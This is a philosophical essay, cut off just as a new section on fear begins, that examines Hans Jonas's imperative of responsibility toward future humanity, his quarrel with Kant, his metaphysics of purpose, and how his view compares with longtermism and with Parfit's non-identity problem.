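# Hans Jonas's imperative of responsibility and the ethics of long-range technological risk

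## Hans Jonas and his claim that technology requires a new ethics

Hans Jonas (1903–1993) was a German-born American philosopher best known for arguing that modern technology has given human beings a new duty. People in earlier ages could kill one another and ruin cities, but they could not end human life altogether or alter it permanently, so no moral code had to forbid doing so. Jonas thought this had changed in the twentieth century, and he proposed a new rule, the imperative of responsibility, which requires that the effects of our actions leave genuine human life possible indefinitely. By "genuine" he meant human life that not only survives but also keeps what he took to be essential to it, above all the capacity to be responsible.

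### Life and works

Jonas grew up in a Jewish family in Mönchengladbach, in western Germany. In 1921 he began studying philosophy at Freiburg, where he attended Martin Heidegger's seminars, and in 1924 he followed Heidegger to Marburg. There he also studied with the theologian Rudolf Bultmann, who drew him to Gnosticism, a group of religious movements of late antiquity whose followers saw the world as a hostile place of exile. Jonas wrote his doctoral thesis on Gnosticism. He left Germany in 1933, the year Heidegger joined the Nazi Party, first for England and then for Palestine. During the Second World War he served in the British Army's Jewish Brigade. When he returned to his home town as a soldier, he learned that the Nazis had sent his mother to the gas chambers at Auschwitz, and he refused to settle in Germany again. From 1955 to 1976 he taught at the New School for Social Research in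 New York.

In *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, Bertrand Guillaume (2019) traces one concern through Jonas's whole career, from ancient religion to the ethics of technology. Jonas noticed that the Gnostics and the existentialists of his own day both pictured the human being as a stranger in nature, though the Gnostics saw nature as hostile and the existentialists saw it as indifferent. From the 1950s he worked on a philosophy of biology meant to repair this split between humans and nature. He began with metabolism. An organism stays alive only by constantly exchanging matter with its surroundings, so its existence is always precarious and it must work to maintain it. If that is right, purposes and stakes existed in nature well before humans did, and humans are not the only things of value in the universe.

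Jonas's work on ethics came after his other philosophical work. Theis (2019), in *Hans Jonas' Ethik der Verantwortung*, dates his closer engagement with moral questions to the end of the 1960s, when he wrote essays on medical experiments and the definition of death, often for quite accidental reasons. In 1972 he gave a lecture in Los Angeles, "Technology and Responsibility", which stated the idea underlying all these essays. Much of the lecture reappears in the opening chapter of his main work, *Das Prinzip Verantwortung* (1979), published in English in 1984 as *The Imperative of Responsibility*. The German book sold some 200,000 copies and became a reference work for the environmental movement, though Theis remarks that it was read selectively.

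### What earlier ethics took for granted

Jonas (1972), in *Technology and Responsibility*, claimed that all earlier moral systems, despite their disagreements, shared three unstated assumptions. The first is that human nature and the nature of things fix the human condition once and for all. The second is that, on that basis, it is not hard to work out what is good for human beings. The third is that human action, and therefore responsibility, does not reach very far.

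Jonas illustrates this with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone* that praises human cleverness. Humans cross the winter sea, plough the earth, net birds and fish, and cure diseases. Yet the earth in the poem is deathless and unwearied, and ploughing it year after year does it no harm. Because humans in this picture affect nature so little, they need only skill to deal with it, and morality applies to how people treat each other in the city. Jonas allowed one exception, medicine, which he saw as a technical art with moral weight.

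Traditional maxims such as "Love thy neighbor as thyself", the golden rule, and Kant's ban on treating a person merely as a means all concern people who are alive at the same time and deal with each other. People left the long-run consequences of an act to chance, fate or providence, and nobody blamed a person for the remote, unintended effects of a well-meant, well-considered act. Acting morally therefore required only modest knowledge. Kant thought a person of ordinary intelligence could find the right course as reliably as any philosopher, and even Aristotle, who asked for more judgment and experience, did not ask for science.

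Jonas was describing how people saw their situation. He wrote that man's inroads into nature were superficial "as seen by himself", so his case does not depend on whether ancient farming and logging really left the land unharmed. It does depend on his claim being true of "all" earlier ethics. One Greek chorus and a handful of maxims are thin evidence about every moral system before 1972, and by the time of the book Jonas was answering counterexamples.

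Part of what has changed is the scale of human power, which now extends to the whole biosphere, something ethics could previously ignore. The effects of that power are also irreversible, since a lost species or an altered climate does not recover. In the older view, mistakes had no lasting effect. Cities rose and fell and families prospered and declined, but the human condition ended up where it had always been.

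The most interesting part of Jonas's diagnosis is that the effects of technological acts accumulate. Traditional ethics, he added in 1979, considered only conduct that does not accumulate. Someone choosing between courage and cowardice, or between truth and a lie, faces the same choice people faced a thousand years ago. Each technological act, however, changes the conditions for the next, so later agents face situations nobody has been in before, where past experience is of little use. The process may eventually use up the conditions it started from. A fishery illustrates this, though the example is not Jonas's. Each boat adds a little to the catch, and each season begins with the stock that earlier seasons left. A fleet can destroy the fish it depends on without any captain doing anything his grandfather would have thought wrong.

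The assumption of a fixed human condition also fails because people have begun to apply technology to themselves. Jonas mentioned longer lifespans, control of behavior by drugs and electrodes, and genetic design. If people can choose what the human condition will be, they can no longer use it to determine the human good.

Jonas said that the older morality of justice, charity and honesty still holds in everyday dealings. In *The concept of responsibility*, Jonas (1981) later set out his argument for adding to it as a syllogism. He argued that technological power has decisively changed the nature and scope of human action, and that an ethics must match the kinds of action it governs. He concluded that we must review ethical theory and, if necessary, revise it.

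A critic will challenge the "if necessary". One can accept both premises and reply that the old principles already cover the new cases, since the rule against poisoning people also protects people who live later. Jonas had already rejected this reply in 1972. He held that technology does more than supply new cases for received rules, and that it opens a dimension of ethics without precedent. To support this claim, he needs a duty that the received rules cannot produce.

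### Power and foresight

If actions reach across centuries, good will and common sense are no longer enough to act well. Jonas concluded that knowledge becomes a prime duty, and that this knowledge must match the causal reach of our actions. He conceded that it can't, because predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge that gives us our power.

Foresight would plausibly keep lagging behind technological power because engineers need to understand a thing to build it, but to know what it will do over a hundred years, they would also have to understand everything it will come into contact with, including whatever other people invent in the meantime. *Technology, Philosophy, and Faith*, a review of the English edition in the Claremont Review of Books, makes the stronger claim that power grows exponentially while the ability to anticipate results tends to shrink. Jonas's 1972 argument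 does not require that ability to shrink, since forecasting could improve every decade and still fall further behind if power grew faster.

Jonas argued that ignorance, which was an excuse in older morality, no longer provides "an alibi". Once we admit that we cannot foresee the final effects of our technology, that admission becomes part of our ethics, and ignorance is "itself a reason for responsible restraint". He called restraint second best to the wisdom we would need to choose well. He also asked for a new kind of humility. People were once humble because they were weak, but he thought they should now be humble because their power exceeds their ability to foresee, evaluate and judge.

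Evaluation and judgment belong on that list, because even a perfect forecast would not settle which future to choose. Jonas, who wrote that "we need wisdom most when we believe in it least," thought his contemporaries had largely stopped believing in objective values to choose by.

Ignorance alone is not a reason for restraint, because if nobody can foresee the distant effects of using a technology, nobody can foresee the distant effects of leaving it alone either. The case for restraint has to rest on something we do know, and Jonas offers two candidates in the lecture. He thought we know that the remote effects are extreme, because they concern the condition of the whole planet and the kind of creatures that will live on it. He also thought we know that many of them are irreversible, whereas a step not taken today can usually be taken later. An engineer or a doctor would naturally reply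 that this answer is incomplete. The reply has some force, because waiting can also do permanent damage, for instance to patients who die before a treatment arrives. Jonas later gave a separate argument for how to decide when forecasts conflict.

### The imperative of responsibility

Jonas worded his rule in four ways. In the best-known version, the effects of our actions must be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life". He also put this negatively: the effects must not destroy the future possibility of such life. In a shorter version, we must not compromise the conditions for humanity to continue indefinitely on earth. In the most general, our present choices must include the future wholeness of Man among the things we will.

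Jonas presented these versions as equivalent, but they are not quite. The short version requires only that human beings continue to exist, however degraded. The best-known version and its negative counterpart protect a particular kind of life. The most general version goes further and concerns what we will, while the others concern only what our actions cause. The difference matters in practice, since a drug that made everyone docile and long-lived might satisfy the short version but violate the rest. Jonas's considered view is clear enough from the preface of the 1979 book, cited by Theis, where he wrote that ethics must look after the integrity of the human essence as well as physical survival.

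### The contrast with Kant

To show that this is a new kind of duty, Jonas contrasted it with Kant's categorical imperative. Kant asks each person to act so that they can will the principle of their action, their "maxim", as a universal law. His standard example is the lying promise. If everyone made promises they meant to break, nobody would believe a promise, and the liar's plan would defeat itself. Jonas therefore reads the "can" in "can will" as logical. On his reading, Kant's test is whether the general practice is consistent with itself, regardless of whether it inspires moral approval or horror.

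This test of consistency does not rule out the end of humanity. The idea of one generation living splendidly, using everything up and leaving no successors may be appalling, but it contains no contradiction. Neither does the reverse case, in which the present generation suffers or partly dies out so that later ones may flourish. The series of generations continues only in the second case, but a rule about consistency within the series cannot establish whether there should be a series. Jonas believed that there should, even if unhappiness always outweighed happiness, and even if immorality outweighed morality. He thought only metaphysics could justify that belief, and in stating the imperative he took it as an axiom.

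Jonas illustrated the point in his 1979 book. He granted that a person can, without inconsistency, prefer that he and the whole species have a brief period of intense self-assertion rather than a dull and endless existence. But he argued that though we may risk our own lives, we may not risk humanity's. Achilles was entitled to choose a short life of glorious deeds over a long and safe one, but he was choosing for himself, and he assumed that people would remain to tell stories about him.

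Kantians can fairly complain that Jonas uses the narrowest version of Kant's test. Kant also rejected some maxims that are conceivable as universal laws, such as never helping anyone, because no rational being could will to live in such a world. It is less clear whether this broader test would rule out a generation's choice to be the last, since that generation would leave behind nobody in need of help.

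Jonas also distinguished his imperative from Kant's by who is acting. Kant's rule is for the individual, and its universal law is a thought experiment. A person who asks what would happen if everyone lied does not suppose that their own lie will cause everyone to lie, and the real consequences play no part in the test. The imperative of responsibility concerns what a whole society does together, and its universality is literal because the practices of industrial civilization do spread over the earth. Jonas therefore addressed his rule to public policy more than to private conduct. He also gave it a time horizon that extends into the real future, which Kant's test lacks because it concerns only a timeless order of consistent wills.

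Jonas awkwardly worded his imperative in terms of "your action", though hardly any single person's action could endanger the permanence of human life. A commuter who drives to work satisfies it every day. Read literally, the imperative constrains almost nobody, and it has force only when "you" means a government, an industry or a generation.

### Earlier thinkers on posterity

Kant is a good counterexample to the claim that earlier ethics dealt only with the present, because he also thought about later generations. In *Idea for a Universal History from a Cosmopolitan Point of View* (1784), he found it strange that earlier generations seem to toil only for the sake of later ones, for whom they lay the foundations. VoegelinView's *Kant's Teaching of Historical Progress and Its Cosmopolitan Goal* quotes his hope that we can hasten a happier time "for our posterity", and his advice that children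 should learn to rejoice in the world's progress even when it brings them no advantage.

Some recent scholars have built on such passages. Eterović (2022), in *Grounding Responsibility to Future Generations from a Kantian Standpoint*, groups Jonas's objections to Kant into formalism, presentism and individualism, and argues that Kant's work answers each, including with a collective responsibility for moral progress that extends to future generations. Morán Roa (2025), in *A Kantian perspective on moral duty concerning far distant generations*, also finds a Kantian basis for duties to future generations, but doubts that these duties can move individuals to act and looks to Kant's theory of law instead. This turn to law comes close to conceding Jonas's point that the duty belongs to public policy.

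Still, caring for posterity is different from having a duty to ensure that posterity exists. *El deber procreativo de Jonas y el problema de la no-identidad* (2020) defends a Kantian reading that brings the interests of future generations into ethics, but interests presuppose someone who has them. When Kant wrote about generations laboring for their descendants, he assumed those descendants would exist. Jonas's imperative applies where this can no longer be assumed, and there I think the narrower form of his claim to novelty holds up against Kant. His more careful phrasing in 1972 already fits this narrower form, since he wrote that no previous ethics "had to consider" the far-off future of the species or its existence.

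By 1979 Jonas had collected three counterexamples of his own. One was the religious believer who gives up earthly happiness for eternal life. Jonas replied that God causes the future reward, while the believer's conduct only makes the person worthy of it. He added that worthiness usually comes from justice, charity and sincerity, the ordinary virtues of the present. The hard case is Pascal's wager, in which a person stakes all of this life on an infinite prize. Jonas thought the wager lacks an ethical link between act and outcome, unless one holds that the body is sinful and the world wicked, in which case self-denial is the best way to live now.

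Jonas also considered whether statesmen had practiced an ethics of the future. The Greeks praised the lawgivers Solon and Lycurgus because their constitutions lasted, but Jonas argued that both men were trying to build a state that would be good in their own time. Since human nature did not change, a good state would stay good, and its durability was a by-product. Jonas cited Socrates' complaint that the Athenian leader Pericles had turned the Athenians' heads and corrupted them with his grand projects while he was still in office. Socrates did not base his complaint on the projects' eventual failure.

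Jonas's last example was revolutionary Marxism. The revolutionary acts for a future that neither the agents nor the victims will live to enjoy, and judges present conduct by what it contributes to that future. Jonas granted that this is fully an ethics of the future, with long-range forecasts, all of future humanity as its object and a serious regard for the power of technology. Boyer (2014), in *The Ethics of Hans Jonas against (Marxist) Utopia*, quotes the preface of Jonas's book to the same effect. By his own account, then, Jonas's claim about "all previous ethics" is false as stated.

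Jonas disputed the kind of future the Marxists wanted. They looked forward to a true human being whom history had yet to produce, and they were ready to treat living people as a means to that end. Jonas called his own ethics anti-utopian, and in the book's closing chapter he argued that the true human being, ambivalence included, is already here.

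## Why humanity ought to continue

In his 1972 lecture Jonas assumed that there ought to be human beings in the future, and in his 1979 book he tried to give reasons for it. He needed an unusual kind of reason because the obvious one, that we owe it to later generations to keep the human race going, fails. If we let humanity die out, those generations will never exist, and we will have wronged nobody.

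Tiarsmith (2013), in *On the Outcry of Mute Things*, shows a problem for theories of justice, such as John Rawls's, that assume there will be later generations. Under these theories, we wrong our successors by leaving them a depleted world, but we can avoid that wrong by depleting it so thoroughly that we have no successors. Jonas therefore asked first why there should be people at all, and looked for the answer in his philosophy of biology.

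### The argument in five steps

Jonas spread the argument over several chapters. Put in order, it runs as follows.

1. Organisms keep themselves in existence by metabolism, so they have purposes of their own, at the very least the purpose of staying alive. Jonas argues for this from biology.
2. Having purposes is better than having none. This is an axiom, and Jonas calls it one.
3. Whatever is good in itself ought to exist, so living things make a claim on anyone who has power over them. Jonas derives the "ought to exist" from the meaning of "good in itself", and he supports the claim on us with the example of a newborn child.
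4. Only human beings can recognize such a claim and answer for other beings. Jonas offers this as a fact about the creatures we know.
5. There must therefore go on being humans. This is the conclusion, but it needs one more premise: that the existence of responsible beings is itself worth preserving.

Jonas had tried a narrower version of this argument in an earlier essay, a reply to the economist Adolph Lowe. He argued that economic life rests on two biological facts. Metabolism gives people needs, and reproduction gives them a concern for those who come after, so economics already contains a rule against destroying the economic life of the future. Tiarsmith objects that twenty male sailors shipwrecked on an island could divide up the land and trade without any prospect of children. The argument in the book avoids this problem because it starts from life in general.

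### Metabolism and purpose

An organism has to keep replacing its matter to survive, while a stone lasts by remaining the same matter. Jonas saw this as a first kind of freedom, but one tied to need, since the organism does not depend on any particular bit of matter but must always find more. Chernilo's *Responsibility* explains that Jonas thought freedom requires necessity, whereas philosophers after Kant had usually opposed the two. Because an organism, unlike a stone, has something to lose, Jonas inferred that staying alive matters to the organism itself, whether or not it can think about it.

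A candle flame also keeps its shape while matter passes through it, but nobody thinks a flame cares whether it goes out. The exchange of matter therefore cannot be the whole argument, and Jonas found further support in evolution. Materialists had concluded from Darwin that human beings, who descend from simpler organisms, are only complicated mechanisms. Jonas reasoned in the opposite direction, from humans to simpler organisms. We know from our own case that at least one kind of organism has an inner life, with aims and fears. If humans descend from simple organisms by small steps, something of that inner life, however faint, must be present in much simpler organisms too. As Dinneen (2014) points out in *Hans Jonas's Noble 'Heuristics of Fear'*, evolution is the axiomatic starting point of Jonas's ontology, his theory of what exists.

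The continuity between humans and the rest of nature does not prove that all of nature has aims. A child who can read developed by small steps from a fertilized egg, but the egg was not even slightly literate. Bertrand Guillaume notes that Jonas extrapolates boldly from the experience of having a human body to all of nature. A Darwinian will add that natural selection explains why organisms behave as if they had aims, without assuming that they do.

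Jonas's argument may not require that simple organisms have an inner life. A bacterium swims toward sugar, and sugar is good for it in a sense in which nothing is good for a stone. That is hard to deny, and it is enough to start the argument. But the less it takes to have a purpose, the harder it is to see why having one should be so valuable.

Jonas also had to say whose purpose counts. A clock's purpose belongs to the clockmaker. A court of law is a human product too, but Jonas thought it has a purpose of its own because the judges who staff it themselves aim at justice. On this account, nobody can have a duty to a clock for the clock's own sake, and Jonas thought the same of machines generally.

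### The axiom

Jonas claimed to know with "intuitive certainty" that the capacity to have purposes is "infinitely superior to any purposelessness of being". He did not think anyone could prove this, but he tried to show that denying it raises problems.

Someone who holds, as in the doctrine of nirvana, that it would be better to be free of all purposes still has the purpose of becoming free of them. Jonas concluded that we must either accept this paradox or grant that purpose is good in itself. The argument is weak, because it shows at most that people who argue against purposes have at least one. An insomniac spends his waking hours trying to fall asleep, and this does not show that being awake is better than being asleep.

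*Responsibility to Others in the Future* (2021) reconstructs a second argument from Jonas. Only something that exists can have value, and the mere capacity for value is already a kind of value. Being is therefore preferable to nothingness, whatever it contains. But only something that exists can have *negative* value, too. A universe that contained nothing but pain would have a great deal of negative value, while an empty universe would have none. Jonas saw this and replied that even the capacity for bad things counts in favor of being, because it leaves open the difference between good and bad. That reply will not satisfy a pessimist, and it seems to restate the axiom.

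In an endnote, Jonas admitted that his axiom was "somewhat of an argumentum ad hominem", because it "exploits a spontaneous preference for one of two logically possible alternatives". The other alternative is that purpose has no value. He added that his bias perhaps restores a balance, since philosophy, long secluded with natural science, had hardly considered this preference. In the main text, he allowed that accepting the axiom may be a "matter of ultimate metaphysical choice".

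Dinneen denies that Jonas was confessing to the fallacy of attacking an opponent's character. He compares the endnote with Spinoza's practice of fitting an argument to what an audience can accept, and he suspects that Jonas wrote more from political urgency than from philosophical certainty. A plainer reading is that nobody can prove an axiom, so Jonas could only point out to readers that they already believed it. Most people who pick up a book about the future of humanity already prefer a world with purposes in it, but Jonas has little to say to those who don't.

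### From value to duty

Jonas argued that something good in itself ought to exist, because that is what "good in itself" means. We have reason to want a hammer only as long as we want to drive in nails, but if something is good in itself, its goodness does not depend on what we want. Someone who asks why it ought to exist has therefore misunderstood the phrase.

Jonas held that a good thing creates a duty only when it is vulnerable and somebody has power over it. He thought, for instance, that people must stop killing the great whales. Tiarsmith points out that we have no parallel duty to save every species that other species are driving to extinction, because those species are not at our mercy.

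Tiarsmith suspects that talk of what ought to exist is unnecessary. If an unforeseen comet wiped out humanity, nobody would have failed in a duty, even though it would still be true that humanity ought to exist. Only human action makes the moral difference, so Tiarsmith asks why we shouldn't begin with action. But Tiarsmith agrees that if astronomers saw the comet coming a hundred years ahead, we would have to try to save humanity. We would have to try because its destruction would be a loss, and the claim that humanity ought to exist is meant to explain why it would be a loss.

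Jonas had another reason for putting value in nature. He thought that modern science had stripped the world of value in two stages. Descartes separated mind from matter and left value only in the mind. Darwin then put human beings back among the animals, so they lost their special status too. After that, value could come only from somebody's will. Jonas objected that a will cannot bind itself, since I can cancel any rule I set for myself.

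A problem with the argument is that it gives every living thing a claim on us. A patient who takes antibiotics kills billions of organisms, each of which, on Jonas's view, is an end in itself. Jonas suggested ranking beings by the richness of their purposes, with humans first because they can choose their ends, but he never worked the ranking out. The case for putting humans first therefore rests more on their unique ability to take responsibility, which he discussed at much greater length.

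### The parent, the statesman and the newborn

Holding people responsible usually means making them answer for what they have done. Jonas was more interested in responsibility *for* something that needs looking after, and he took the parent and the statesman as his models. According to the Claremont Review of Books, parents have their responsibility by nature, while the statesman chooses his by seeking power.

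In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that the responsibilities of parents and statesmen share three features. They are total, covering the whole life of the child or the community, from physical survival to education and happiness. A ship's captain, by contrast, is responsible only for getting the passengers safely into port. They are also continuous. A doctor's responsibility ends with the treatment, but parents and governments cannot pause theirs, because children and citizens go on having needs. Finally, they extend to a future beyond the agent's control. Parents raise a child who will one day make decisions without them, and statesmen have to ensure that later statesmen still have something to decide.

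The last of these matters most to Jonas's argument. Just as a good parent does not plan a child's whole adult life, the present generation should keep the future open without designing it. The comparison is imperfect because children grow up and can tell their parents what they did wrong, whereas people who live in five hundred years will never be able to argue with us. Citizens are also not children, and it can be dangerous for a statesman to forget this.

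Jonas's central example is the newborn child. He wrote that its mere breathing "uncontradictably addresses an ought to the world around", by which he meant that the people nearby have a duty to look after the child. "Look and you know," he added. He meant this one case to refute the rule that no fact can by itself impose a duty.

A follower of David Hume, who is usually credited with the rule that an "ought" cannot be derived from an "is", will say that Jonas's example of the newborn works only if we add the premise that one ought to help the helpless. We add it so fast that we seem to see the duty in the child. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* also objects that some people may feel nothing in front of a newborn, and that a single such person would be enough to show that Jonas's theory is not universally valid. But a person who feels nothing may be failing to notice something, as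 a color-blind person does, and Jonas held that the child's claim would stand even if instinct did not support it. The Humean objection is more serious. Jonas could reply that "helpless newborn" is not a neutral description to which we then attach a value, since anyone who sees only a mass of cells has not seen what is there. That is a respectable position in ethics, but readers have to accept it before the example can persuade them.

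Even if the example works, it concerns a child who already exists. Parents must feed their baby, but it does not follow that anyone must have a baby. Jonas acknowledged that one cannot derive a duty to have descendants simply by extending the duty to look after them, which is why he also needed the metaphysics.

### Why rights and reciprocity do not help

Most of our duties correspond to someone else's rights, and most rights belong to people who have duties to us in return. If two people make promises to each other, for example, each must keep theirs. There is no such exchange with people of the distant future, who can't help us, harm us, or hold us to account.

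A duty to future people might rest on rights without reciprocity, since a baby plausibly has rights although it owes nobody anything. Joel Feinberg, an American philosopher whom Tiarsmith quotes, thought that future people have rights against us now, but only if they will exist. If there are going to be people in 2300, we must not poison their water. But nobody has an interest in coming into existence, so nobody has a right to it on that basis, and Feinberg could find no other ground for such a right. Jonas likewise concluded that the duty to ensure a future humanity must be independent of any idea of a right, and therefore of reciprocity.

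Jonas argued that no one can release us from the duty to ensure that humanity continues. People can usually waive their rights, but the unborn can't consent to their own nonexistence, and he thought it almost insane to attribute such consent to them. He allowed that an individual may sometimes have a right to commit suicide, but "under no circumstances has mankind that right".

### The idea of Man and the non-identity problem

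Jonas held that, strictly speaking, we owe the existence of a future humanity to the "idea of Man", not to future individuals. The phrase is obscure, as the German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher complained in a 1983 review. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* interprets it as the idea of a being that can bear responsibility. On this reading, there must always be such beings, but it does not matter which individuals they are.

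A comparison that is not Jonas's may make this less strange. A town can have a duty to keep its fire station staffed without owing the job to anyone in particular. None of the people it might have hired has grounds for complaint if it hires somebody else, but the town still fails in its duty if it closes the station.

This bears on the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit made famous in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose a country can either conserve its resources or use them up quickly. The choice will affect where people work, whom they meet and when they have children, so after two or three centuries, nobody alive would have existed under the other policy. Now suppose the country uses up its resources, and the people alive by then have hard lives that are still worth living. The policy has not made any of them worse off, because without it they would never have existed.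 Yet it still seems wrong, and the problem is to explain why.

Jonas avoids the puzzle because the duty he describes does not depend on harm to particular people. A policy that makes responsible human life impossible violates the duty, no matter who would have lived. So does one that produces people who are content but can no longer take responsibility for anything, even though they would not complain and might thank us. Jonas foresaw this case. He observed that our successors' wishes can be "of our own making", and he wrote that we must instead consult the "'ought' that stands above both of us".

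Jonas does not solve the whole problem, however. In Parfit's example, the people of the later time are poorer but still able to take responsibility, so the idea of Man is intact. Most people still think that the country chose badly, and Jonas's duty to keep humanity in existence cannot explain why. To explain it, we need a way to say that one future is worse than another even though it is worse for nobody.

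Parfit proposed judging outcomes impersonally, by how well off people are, whoever they turn out to be. Moreta Reyes (2025), in *La última frontera de la filosofía*, combines Jonas with Parfit on this basis, taking from Jonas the reason why humanity must continue and from Parfit the way to think about it. The combination is attractive because each covers a case that the other handles badly. But the two fit together less well than Moreta Reyes suggests. He ascribes to Parfit the view that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total well-being. Parfit resisted that view because it implies that an enormous population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller, flourishing one. And Jonas did not think that happiness, which he considered an uncertain concept, was the right measure at all.

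An unconditional duty to an idea can also burden living people. *El deber procreativo de Jonas y el problema de la no-identidad* argues that fulfilling humanity's duty to exist could mean violating their autonomy. Jonas's duty falls on humanity as a whole and does not require every person to reproduce, but if almost everyone freely decided not to have children, somebody would have to have them. Chernilo raises a related worry about people who are too poor to live a fully human life now, and whose only way out may be to use resources that later generations will need. If the duty protects human life worthy of the name, it is strange for it to put the lives of later generations ahead of theirs.

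### Objections to the foundations

The best-known objection is that Jonas derives an "ought" from an "is". Jonas replied that the ban on doing so already assumes a picture of the world with no value in it. If facts are defined as value-free, no values follow from them. He said that other pictures are possible and that the ban is no argument against them.

Tiarsmith, drawing on the German philosopher Vittorio Hösle, thinks that changing the picture does not solve the problem. The capacity to choose purposes makes both good and evil actions possible. A torturer has purposes and pursues them with skill. So perhaps the capacity is valuable only as a means, when people use it well. Jonas can reply that good action is impossible without beings who can choose, and that he never claimed every purpose is good. Both points are true, but they are also consistent with Tiarsmith's alternative, that the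 capacity has no value of its own.

Guillaume's diagnosis seems more accurate. He thinks Jonas never slips from facts to values, because Jonas reasons about values from the start, so much so that the argument risks being tautological. Jonas says that life is valuable, that valuable things ought to exist and that life therefore ought to exist. Each step is legitimate, but anyone who doubts the conclusion will doubt the first premise for the same reasons, so the argument does little to persuade them.

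A later step in Jonas's argument is also circular. He held that responsibility obliges those who have it to ensure that there will be others who have it. In the fire station example, the town needs firefighters because its houses may burn. If all the houses were gone, the town would have no duty to keep hiring firefighters just so that there would always be some. Likewise, our responsibility for vulnerable things does not imply that there must always be somebody responsible. Humans could perhaps protect whales from asteroids, but the main threat to whales at present is humans.

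Jonas seems to have noticed the gap. In a later lecture he supplied the missing premise, saying that we directly recognize the capacity for responsibility as a value, one that surpasses everything before it in nature. He admitted that this is not a proof. Tiarsmith rejects the premise because an intuition, like a preference, gives us no answer to people who do not share it. This standard is rather harsh, since most moral beliefs would fail it, including the belief that pain is bad.

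Several critics suspect that Jonas's argument depends on religion. Guillaume observes that Jonas officially refused to rely on it and based his case entirely on a rational metaphysics, which he never quite established. Yet Jonas also wrote of a "scattering of germinal appetitive inwardness" through all matter, which to Guillaume sounds like a divine soul spread through the universe. Chernilo finds a conception of the divine in Jonas's talk of man as the image of God. A "silent plea" from nature is also easier to understand if there is a being who makes it. But Lawrence Vogel, a leading interpreter of Jonas, reads him as locating the good in living nature, with humanity as its highest expression. On that reading the argument does not need a creator. Besides, an idea with a religious history may still be true. The fair complaint is that Jonas's language sometimes makes his secular premises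 sound as authoritative as a divine command would be, though they are not.

### The duty without the metaphysics

Perhaps one can keep the duty without the philosophy of nature, as Tiarsmith tries to do. He argues that if any moral principle is binding, we must also preserve whatever it needs in order to apply, and every moral principle needs people. We can't hold that justice matters supremely and be indifferent to whether there will be any. This argument is ingenious, but it runs into the same trouble as the firefighters, because my duty to keep my promises doesn't oblige me to ensure that people go on making them.

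The German philosopher Karl-Otto Apel held that anyone who argues seriously already appeals to a community of people who could assess the reasons, and that this community has no fixed limit in time. So anyone who argues that it is permissible for humanity to end relies on something that the end of humanity would destroy. *Responsibility to Others in the Future* objects that Apel, like Rawls, has to treat future people as partners in an exchange with us, while Jonas lets them remain strangers. Apel's approach has the advantage of needing no axiom about nature, but it shows only what people commit themselves to while they argue, and a generation could lose interest in arguing.

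Two more recent philosophers base their arguments more closely on what people care about. Samuel Scheffler asks us to imagine learning that the world will end thirty days after our death. He thinks that many of our activities, such as cancer research, would then seem pointless, and that we therefore depend on future people more than we realize. Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, much as a great work of art or a species is, and that this gives us reason to preserve it without implying a duty to create as many happy people as possible.

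*The Threat of Extinction and the Value of Humanity* (2024), a paper for the annual meeting of the American Academy of Religion, compares Jonas with Frick and Scheffler. It finds that Frick and Scheffler offer only weak, qualified reasons for humanity to continue, because other concerns can outweigh them. Jonas's duty does not depend on how much we value humanity or how happy its members are. The paper also prefers Jonas's moral psychology to recent analytic discussions of future generations, which it finds oddly impersonal. Jonas knew that people must feel a duty before they will act on it, and the bond between parent and child shows where such a feeling could come from.

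The same paper questions whether Jonas can ignore quality of life. For Jonas the mere possibility of value is enough. Why should we value that possibility if it leads mostly to misery? The paper concludes that an idea of Man that is neutral between joy and suffering cannot support a duty to continue the species. This seems right if Jonas relies only on the axiom about purposes. He does better with the claim that responsibility is valuable in itself, since people can take responsibility for one another in terrible conditions, and often have. But extreme and endless suffering would presumably destroy that capacity too, and it is hard to believe that a future in which nearly everyone suffers horribly would be fine so long as a few people remained capable of responsibility.

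Without Jonas's metaphysics, one can still hold, as Scheffler and Frick do, that there are strong reasons to prevent human extinction. But these reasons do not amount to the unconditional duty that Jonas wanted.

### A minimum and a maximum

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) defend the stronger thesis that effects on the far future are the most important factor both in how good our options are and in what we ought to do. They do not assume that only consequences matter, but the usual case for such views compares futures by their expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

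Moreta Reyes cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's figure of ten quadrillion future lives, which Bostrom reached by assuming that a billion people at a time live on earth for another billion years. On that figure, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million saves a hundred million lives in expectation.

Jonas and the longtermists agree that human extinction would be a special kind of catastrophe and that we must consider people in the distant future. They disagree about what we must do for the future. Jonas requires only that human beings exist and be able to live genuinely human lives. Once that is secure, his imperative is satisfied, whether the future holds ten billion people or ten trillion. An ethics that maximizes expected value, by contrast, sets no level at which the future is good enough. Schuster and Woods, in *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk*, stress that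 on Jonas's view humans have no duty to perfect themselves, abolish suffering or realize their every potential.

Jonas's imperative can conflict with maximizing expected value. Suppose one policy keeps humanity safe at its present level, which we count as a value of 1. Another has a one percent chance of ending humanity and otherwise makes the future a hundred times better. The second policy has an expected value of 99, so a maximizer would choose it. Jonas forbids it because, in his view, no improvement entitles us to risk humanity's existence.

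Jonas and the longtermists also differ about whether extinction could ever be the right choice. In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew describes longtermists as holding that morality requires us to do whatever produces the most good in expectation, once we have settled what counts as good. He objects that morality may require more caution about risk. A long future might be full of misery, and someone who gives enough weight to that possibility should want humanity to end sooner. Many readers will take this as a reason to reject one of his premises. Jonas does not face this question, because the duty he defends does not depend on the balance of good and bad. That is an advantage, but it comes from an indifference to suffering that makes his position hard to accept in the worst cases.

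Jonas's minimum also demands more than it seems to, since he wanted a world fit for human beings "through all future time". Schuster and Woods think that no ethics should promise this, because the sun will eventually make the earth uninhabitable, and they would prefer a horizon of about a hundred thousand years. Tiarsmith takes the demand literally and concludes that if humans are still around, they will have to try to settle other planets before the oceans boil in about 3.5 billion years, when the sun will be forty percent brighter. Longtermists often recommend settling space because it would allow for many more lives. Jonas's followers could end up recommending it too, but only to keep the species going.

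A minimal rule against endangering humanity also has a practical weakness. It gives clear guidance when one option endangers humanity and the other does not. But burning coal, nuclear power and a sudden energy shortage all carry some risk of disaster. If every option carries some chance of ending or ruining human life, we can't use the rule to choose between them unless we also have a way to judge the dangers.

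## Fear as a way to find out what matters

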